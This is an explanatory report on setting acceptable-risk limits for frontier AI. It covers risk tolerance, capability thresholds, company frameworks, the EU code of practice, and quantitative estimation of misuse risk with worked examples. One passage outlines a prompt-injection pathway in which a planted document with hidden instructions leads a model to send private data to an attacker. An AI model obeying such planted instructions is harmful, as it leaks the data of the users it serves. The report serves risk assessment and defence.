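Whoever sets a risk limit must also state what it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. If they had instead kept the limit of 30 in a million for each danger but split the same three dangers into ten, the total permitted risk would have risen to 300 in a million.

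The period and area over which risk is measured also matter. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a yearly assessment could miss it. American nuclear regulators count people within 50 miles of a plant for their societal risk limit, but for AI the area may have to be the whole world.

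### A worked limit

Suppose a company decides to accept at most one expected death a year from one misuse scenario, an attack with a biological weapon that would kill 1,000 people. Expected deaths are the number of added attacks per year, f, multiplied by the deaths in each, N. If L is the most expected deaths the company accepts, then

f ≤ L / N = 1 / 1,000 = 0.001.

The model may therefore add at most 0.001 attacks a year, or one every thousand years on average.

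This is ten times the frequency that British regulators call unacceptable for an accident of the same size in the transport of dangerous substances, so it is less strict than it sounds. It also covers only one scenario and one company. If five companies each accepted one expected death a year from each of ten scenarios, together they would accept 50 expected deaths a year.

The calculation treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as equal to 1,000 accidents with one death each. Many people would consider the disaster worse, because it can overwhelm hospitals and governments as well as kill. Others reply that someone who dies alone loses just as much. A company that wants to give large disasters extra weight can raise N to a power a greater than 1:

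f ≤ L / Nᵃ.

L then limits weighted harm instead of expected deaths. With L still at 1, the permitted number of added events per year changes as follows.

| Deaths per event | No extra weight (a = 1) | Some extra weight (a = 1.5) | Heavy extra weight (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000000001 |

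At a = 2, the limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is a thousand times stricter than before. The limit also depends on where the extra weight begins. If the company squares the number only for the part of the scale above 100 deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.0001, a hundred times looser than the figure in the table. Testing the model cannot show which limit is right, because the limits reflect how much worse the company thinks a large disaster is.

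### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk limit mainly to set their capability thresholds. After choosing the limit, a company builds a risk model that traces the paths from the AI model's abilities to harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, on which the company bases its day-to-day decisions.

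In the worked example, suppose that people attempt such an attack once every two years on average. To stay within 0.001 added attacks a year, the AI model may raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points (0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002). The company would then look for test results that correspond to this much help. If people made five attempts a year, the permitted increase would be only 0.02 percentage points, and the capability threshold would have to be lower for the same AI model. A company that skips this calculation cannot know whether its thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks allow similar amounts of harm.

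Most other industries compare the risk estimate with the limit directly, and Koessler and colleagues see advantages in doing so for AI. The limit applies to harm itself, and it gives a company less room to decide afterwards what counts as acceptable. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, developers understand their models poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

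They conclude that, for now, a risk limit should inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. They propose relying on the limit more heavily as estimates improve.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own risk estimates, if the capabilities bring large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but a company under commercial pressure will usually be able to find one of those reasons. Requiring it to publish the estimate and explain why it kept the threshold would help.

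Later work has put more weight on numbers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. As an illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If the numbers are too uncertain, it proposes defining tiers by harmful scenarios and how far each has come true, and using capabilities only if scenarios don't work either.

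Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a good place to start estimating risk numerically. Existing reporting systems record many attacks, and AI will probably cause small losses before large ones, which would give assessors a chance to correct their estimates. Neither is true of a biological attack or a loss of control.

### What companies have written down

Two years after Koessler and colleagues' proposal, capability thresholds are standard practice, but the risk limits meant to justify them are mostly missing. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria.

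The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and published their reasons. They scored vague promises such as "we may consider" lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores.

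| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what their peers already do. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk limit, such a company would score only 39%, perhaps because the methods needed to score higher do not exist yet.

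All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent, and some quantify it. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But a risk limit needs a probability as well as a severity, and no company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind says it sets no acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models because its thresholds for them are still exploratory.

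Almost no company explained how it set its risk tolerance or sought outside views on it. None showed in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards would together keep the remaining risk within a stated limit.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company could score well with a clear but reckless threshold, or badly despite careful work that it does not publish. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice. Three of the study's authors helped write the framework behind the benchmark, and SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its policy, before the February 2026 rewrite. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about risk tolerance, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

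### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to the total risk, including risk that exists without the model, or only to the risk the model adds, called marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

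They advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because percentages mislead. If the expected number of attacks without the model is 0.002 a year, a 50% increase adds 0.001, which equals the limit in the worked example. If the expected number is 0.02, the same percentage adds 0.01, which is ten times the limit.

Choosing the baseline against which to measure added risk is harder. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each compares its model with the best one its rivals already offer. If each model adds 0.0009 expected attacks a year to that baseline, each stays under the limit of 0.001. After ten releases, the total increase is 0.009 expected attacks a year, or nine expected deaths, though no company has broken its own rule. With a fixed baseline, such as the world before the first release, the second model would have exceeded the limit, at 0.0018.

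Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but their standard is stricter. A new system must be at least as safe overall as those already in use, which rules out a small increase in risk each time.

Several companies' frameworks take competitors' models into account. Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a second model with the same abilities might not reach it.

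A serious reply to this criticism is that one company holding back may not make the world safer if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

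The argument that a model adds little risk because a rival offers a similar one holds only if the rival's model is already available, gives as much help and is as easy to misuse. Companies may be tempted to count models they only expect rivals to release, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each could then behave recklessly because it assumed the others would. When the argument does hold, one company would achieve little by holding back, but the total risk may still be far higher than anyone should accept. The remedy is then a limit that binds all the companies at once. Assessors could avoid some of this confusion by reporting the added risk both against a fixed baseline and against the models already on the market.

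### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an official procedure for deciding whether a frontier model's risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, roughly those that come with the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

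A company that signs the code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. It may give these estimates in words or numbers. The code's examples include a single label such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

The company must also set its acceptance criteria and justify them. For the risks that the code singles out, the criteria must include the capability tiers mentioned earlier and may also include risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how the tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often do not judge the overall risk, and that nobody has settled how to add up harms as different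 as cyberattacks and violations of privacy.

Each criterion needs a safety margin. The company has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users will get around the safeguards. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

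If the risk is not acceptable, the company cannot proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it. Its report to the EU's AI Office must explain why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable.

The code requires companies to estimate risk and decide how much is acceptable, but it does not require a numerical limit to connect the two. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. This does constrain companies. But if a company estimates its risk as "moderate" and its tiers mention only capabilities, it will be hard for the company to show that the tiers keep the risk acceptable, or for the AI Office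 to show otherwise.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

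### Who should choose the limit

One objection is that the choice of a limit is political, because it depends on how much a life is worth, how much weight future generations should get, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Even counting expected deaths involves a moral choice, because it ignores who dies and whether they had any say. Some regulators do take these factors into account. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

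Koessler and colleagues accept the objection but do not think it counts against setting a limit. Companies already make these choices, without saying so, whenever they release a model. Stating a limit at least lets other people dispute the choice.

Companies are poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they profit from a release while most of the people who bear the risk do not. They know their models better than anyone else, which is a reason to have them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority over how much risk the public should bear. Behrens and Özcan found that nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals all separate the two tasks: government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. Caputo and colleagues note that in AI both tasks have so far fallen to the companies.

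Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Regulators could consult the public first, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set its safety goals. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected, and Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for panels that bring together different groups. A regulator could also set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among companies. This would address both the ten small steps and the five companies in the earlier examples.

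Governments have often waited for a disaster before deciding how much risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan cite the US Congress, which passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. AI also raises a jurisdictional problem that dams mostly do not. A government that sets a risk limit for its own AI companies also decides how much risk to impose on people in other countries, who have no vote on it.

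## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

A limit of 0.001 added attacks a year is useful only if someone can estimate how many attacks a model would add. To do this, assessors list the steps that could lead to the harm, give each a probability and account for how the steps influence one another. They run the calculation thousands of times with different inputs and report a range. They usually estimate inherent risk first, assuming that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities.

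### Building scenarios

Touzet and colleagues argue that assessors who estimate risk without scenarios miss some paths to harm. Assessors can build scenarios by working backward from a harm or forward from a cause.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward. The assessor writes the harm at the top, such as a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and asks what would have to happen first. An attacker must obtain a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it. All three are necessary, so the assessor joins them with an AND gate. The attacker might obtain the pathogen by stealing it or by making it. Either is enough, so these go under an OR gate. If the two routes are independent and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

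P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19.

The subtraction removes the cases in which both work, which the sum counts twice.

An event tree starts from a cause and works forward. The cause might be a group with access to an AI model setting out to build a weapon. The tree splits into success and failure at each step, and every path ends in an outcome. Following every path can reveal harms that nobody was looking for, such as a failed attempt that infects people nearby.

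A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues also adapt two other engineering methods to AI. Failure mode and effects analysis lists how each part of a system could fail. System-theoretic process analysis identifies accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly or nobody is properly in control. The system-theoretic method looks like the better fit for AI, since nobody can yet divide a trained model into parts with known failure rates.

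### A worked estimate

Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack. An event tree for one attempt might look like this, with invented figures.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Group obtains the pathogen | 10% | 20% |
| Group produces enough, having obtained it | 5% | 10% |
| Group releases it effectively, having produced it | 20% | 25% |
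| All three | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The model at most doubles the chance of success at any single step, but it makes the whole attempt five times as likely to succeed (2 × 2 × 1.25). Testing only the release step would make the model look almost harmless.

Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year. With it, the number is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The model adds 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average. If each attack kills 1,000 people, the model adds 40 expected deaths a year, forty times the limit in the earlier example.

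The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 0.04 |
| One group a year tries instead of ten | 0.004 |
| 100 groups a year try | 0.4 |
| The model raises success only to 0.2% | 0.01 |
| The model raises success to 2% | 0.19 |
| The model also persuades ten more groups to try | 0.09 |

The estimate varies by a factor of 100 depending on the number of groups, which no test of the model can measure. In the case in the last row, a company that measures how much its model helps an attacker, but not how many new attackers it brings in, would also miss more than half of the added risk.

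### Steps that depend on one another

Each percentage in the event tree after the first applies only to groups that got through the step before. In general, for three steps s₁, s₂ and s₃,

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂),

where the bar means "given that". Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence, and the error can be large.

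If one of the ten groups consists of experts with a 50% chance at each step, and the other nine are novices with a 5% chance, the average chance at each step is 9.5%. An assessor who multiplies the three averages gets 0.09%, which is too low because the groups that get through one step tend to be the ones that get through the next. The experts get through all three steps 12.5% of the time, so the true average across the ten groups is about 1.3%, nearly fifteen times the assessor's figure.

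A Bayesian network shows such links in a diagram. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first affects the second. In this example, an arrow from "skill of the group" to each of the three steps would remove the error. Another node could stand for what the AI model can do, so that an assessor can enter a new test result and see how the risk changes. For continuous quantities, assessors can use copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions so that high values of one tend to go with high values of another.

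### From a single figure to a range

The estimate that ten groups a year will try is uncertain. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from the range assessors consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how probable each level of risk is.

Suppose the assessors' best guess is still ten groups, but they are 90% sure that the number lies between 3 and 32. They estimate that the model adds 0.4 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, and are 90% sure that the true figure lies between 0.08 and 2 percentage points. Both ranges are lopsided because the assessors use lognormal distributions, in which the true number of groups is as likely to be more than three times the best guess as less than a third of it.

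The median simulated result is then 0.04 added attacks a year, and 90% of results fall between about 0.006 and 0.29. The mean is 0.08, twice the median, because a few very high results pull it up. Assessors should therefore say whether their headline figure is the mean or the median. The simulation also treats the two inputs as independent, so the upper end is too low if a more helpful model also attracts more groups.

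The estimates range from one added attack in about 180 years to one in three or four years. This wide range is still useful because only about one result in a thousand falls below the limit of 0.001. Unless the inputs are badly wrong, the unprotected model exceeds the limit, and better figures would not change that. If the limit had been 0.05, in the middle of the range, the same estimates would not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

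### A method that uses bands

Few organisations could model hundreds of dangers in this much detail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a broader but cruder method. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The method begins with a search for hazards, which assessors organise by "aspects" of the AI system. The aspects fall into four categories: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what its surroundings and tools allow it to do, and which parts of the world it could harm. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, such as a well-planned attack, and from incompetence, such as bad decisions in running a power plant. In a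 more thorough assessment, they also examine pairs of aspects, such as cybersecurity knowledge combined with privileged access to a computer system.

For each serious hazard, they trace a risk pathway both forward and backward. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in a store that a model searches. The model takes in the document, retrieves it later while handling a routine request, and forwards private data to the attacker.

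The assessors then estimate each link. In its simplest form, the calculation is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused).

If assessors estimate a 90% chance that the model has the ability, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it within a year, and a 5% chance that the misuse causes the harm, multiplying these gives a 0.45% chance of harm, or about 1 in 220.

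Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place the likelihood of a harm in one of nine bands instead of giving an exact figure. Most of these bands cover a factor of ten. Assessors also place the severity in one of six bands, and a table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Two of the table's nine rows are shown below.

| Severity | Deaths | Risk level at odds of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Risk level at odds of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
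|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | 4 | 1 |
| Tragic | 20 or more | 5 | 2 |
| Severe | 700 or more | 6 | 3 |
| Devastating | 40,000 or more | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more | 8 | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | 9 | 7 |

Bands discourage false precision and let assessors compare very different dangers, but they also hide changes that matter. An attack that kills 1,000 people gets level 6 whether its yearly chance is 2% or 9%, so a model could make the attack more than four times as likely without changing its score. The likelihood scale also has no band for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

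When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest well-supported estimate, and it uses the worst scenario's score as the headline score. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe danger. But a model with fifty scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline score as a model with one, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each level. A risk limit applies to total risk, so checking a model against one still requires adding up the scenarios.

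The method's most useful requirement may be that assessors write down, for every pathway, their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how far the result would change if a key assumption failed. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that different teams may not reproduce each other's figures, and their spreadsheet was an early test version when they described it.

### Asking experts

Most of the probabilities in such an assessment have to come from expert judgement, because nobody has records for most of the steps. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting these judgements. SaferAI's researchers use a version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In its full form, each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts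 then discuss their reasons to clear up misreadings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a simplified pilot on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI.

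The researchers showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises used to test AI models. The fastest human team took 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its AI model could solve. Once a new model has taken the test, an assessor can reuse these estimates by looking up the probability for the hardest task it solved.

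The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

These figures come from very few people. The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the questions. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. Some participants felt pushed toward higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

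The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other gave 33%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group replied that a hacking exercise is a self-contained puzzle, whereas real malware must handle many messy problems at once.

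Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the two groups remained far apart. One expert in the higher group moved from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. An expert's final answer may therefore have depended partly on which group the organisers chose, which is a reason to run several groups and publish their results separately. Murray and colleagues published the individual estimates. They conclude that more hacking exercises won't resolve the disagreement, because the experts differ on what success in an exercise implies about the real world. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with realistic work would reduce that disagreement.

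### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI later extended the approach to whole attacks. It set out the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario,

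expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, the team broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. The team decided against drawing a detailed attack tree for a typical company network because networks differ too much, data on any particular set-up is scarce, and the experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities to be feasible.

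The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The researchers based it mostly on records from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. They then asked how each factor would change as AI models solved harder tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities.

Even so, the work was too much for a human panel to do for all nine scenarios. The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

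Access to the best models of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about victims. Losses were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

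Expected losses appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where nothing had improved for the defenders. This second effect comes from the method and is not evidence about espionage.

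The nine-person panel and the simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70%, for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. These differences compounded, so the panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

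This is a serious problem for the other eight scenarios, which depend entirely on simulated experts. If the same bias applies there, the results understate the risk, perhaps severely. The human panel's estimates also have problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty for one factor. A few very high values also pulled the average of the human results above three-quarters of them.

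Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They suggest comparisons, such as which kinds of attack benefit most from AI, are more reliable. This is probably true within the human-estimated scenario, but comparisons between scenarios could still reflect how the simulated experts handled each scenario.

Panels can be larger when the questions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 international experts. But building a detailed risk model requires people who know both AI and the specific type of attack, and who can spare several weeks.

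### Biological weapons

The risk of biological attacks is harder to estimate than the risk of cyberattacks. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most quantitative evidence on chemical, biological and similar weapons measures ability, through expert ratings or trials of how much a model helps people. Reliable estimates of the risk itself are lacking for events this rare and severe, and the existing estimates are "heavily contested".

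Measurements of ability are uncertain too. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data is uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and laboratory work depends on practical skills nobody has written down. These problems make it hard to estimate how well a group would do without AI, which is the baseline for calculating the added risk.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti (2025), shows how to estimate risk from a test result. Righetti asks what would follow if AI systems enabled more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise pathogens. Anthropic's rule on known weapons addresses a similar question, so the same laboratory trial could inform both the rule and the estimate. He estimates the resulting attacks with a simple model that draws on historical cases,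 expert judgement and reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to suggest a starting frequency. His conclusion is conditional, so new evidence about AI can change the input while the rest of the model stays usable. The estimate is weakest on who would attack, because experts disagree about how seriously to take lone individuals.

Estimates of the danger from engineered pathogens in general show how wide such disagreements can be. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers two scenarios for the risk that future scientific progress could add. Each person's yearly risk of dying from an engineered pathogen rises by 0.0021 percentage points in the first scenario and by 0.0385 in the second, which is broadly in line with specialists' estimates. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 170,000 and 3.1 million additional expected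 deaths a year, respectively. The scenarios differ by a factor of 18 in expected deaths and by a factor of more than 100 in the risk of human extinction.

The study runs its model with both figures. This is better than averaging them because it shows whether a decision depends on whose figure one believes, which an average would hide.

### How well forecasters have done

A risk estimate also includes a forecast of what AI models will be able to do, and the record of such forecasts is discouraging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match leading teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but later tests found that it already had.

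*The AI Risk Spectrum* takes this as a sign that specialists consistently underestimate AI progress in their own fields. One case is not enough to establish that pattern, but it illustrates how much such an error can distort an estimate. In the three-part formula, an assessor who trusted these experts might have put the chance that the capability exists at 5%. The correct figure was 100%, so the final estimate would have been twenty times too low even if the other two factors were correct.

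SaferAI's studies partly avoid this problem because they estimate what would follow if a model reached a certain level, not when it will, and rely on tests to show when it has. Assessors who must look ahead, for example to decide how much protection a model now in training will need, still have to predict the timing. They could at least calculate the risk for a model that improves much faster than expected.

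Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to check than forecasts of abilities. If one expert puts the chance of an attack at 1% a year and another at 5%, ten years without an attack would have a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 60% under the second. This result would favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest testing assessors on past events and on more frequent early signs, such as failed attempts. This would expose careless forecasters, though skill at forecasting frequent events doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting rare ones.

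### Objections to the numbers

Critics of probabilistic assessment often start by pointing out that AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that safety frameworks address, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Even for common harms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how often criminals use AI-generated content for scams and fraud or how much damage this does.

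Estimates can rely partly on evidence about the familiar steps in a scenario. Police and security companies have some evidence on how many ransomware groups exist and what victims pay, even if nobody has seen the same attack with a much better AI model. Researchers are also working on better baselines, for instance through a new study of global cybercrime damages cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

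Multiplying a baseline rate does not work for new kinds of attack. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. Murray and colleagues accept this and add that their method cannot deal with threats nobody has thought of. Assessors should state these limits next to the total.

Rare disasters can make up most of the expected harm, but experts find them hard to picture while estimating an average. Murray and colleagues think assessors should model extreme damage separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount.

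Unlike a failing valve, attackers also react to defenses. Suppose a criminal can choose between two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and a defender halves the chance on one of them. An assessor who assumes that criminals will keep splitting evenly between the routes will report a drop to 7.5%. But criminals who notice the change will all take the other route, and the risk will stay at 10%. Assessors can allow for this by assuming that attackers pick the best route they know. Larger changes in tactics are harder to anticipate. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal and encrypt its victims' data but now often just steals it. Their own models leave out how defenders would respond because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

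A careful elicitation takes weeks or months, and by the time it is finished, the company may have a newer model. Conditional estimates help because assessors can prepare them before the model exists. But once the benchmark saturates, these estimates give the same risk for every better model. Models also solve tasks in different orders, so assessors sometimes have to guess which prepared estimate applies.

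### Why state a rough number

These problems remain even if the assessors keep the number private. Releasing a model implies a figure, and outsiders can often work it out. With ten attempts and a limit of 0.001 added attacks a year, an unprotected model would be acceptable only if it raised each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. A biologist who has watched novices use the model can dispute that figure.

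Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing estimates that they consider unreliable. When two experts write down figures for every step, they can find the step where they disagree and look for evidence about it. In Murray and colleagues' malware pilot, this exercise showed that the experts disagreed more about what a hacking test measures than about AI.

Rough figures are often good enough too. If an event would kill 3.5 million people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 means 350 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 means 3,500. Both are far above a limit of one. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore care more about the right order of magnitude than the exact figure, and they warn against treating a lack of precise data as a reason to do nothing.

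People can still trust precise figures too much, and companies still have reasons to produce low ones. Publishing the range, the inputs and the individual experts' answers along with the result would help with both problems. Readers would see the uncertainty and could easily spot an input that had been changed to get a lower figure.

A written calculation also shows what is most worth finding out, which in the worked example is the number of groups that try.

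## Measuring the risk that remains after safeguards

In the worked example, the inherent risk was 0.04 added attacks a year, forty times the limit of 0.001. The company could release the model only if its safeguards removed at least 97.5% of that risk. To judge whether they do, an assessor has to estimate what share of harmful attempts the safeguards stop, and from which attackers. The assessor also has to estimate how much time and money it takes to get around the safeguards, and how long they keep working.

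### From inherent to residual risk

Suppose the company runs a classifier that screens every request, and one attacking group in ten gets past it. The other nine fall back on the chance of success they would have had without the model, so they add nothing to the risk. What remains is

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 added attacks a year,

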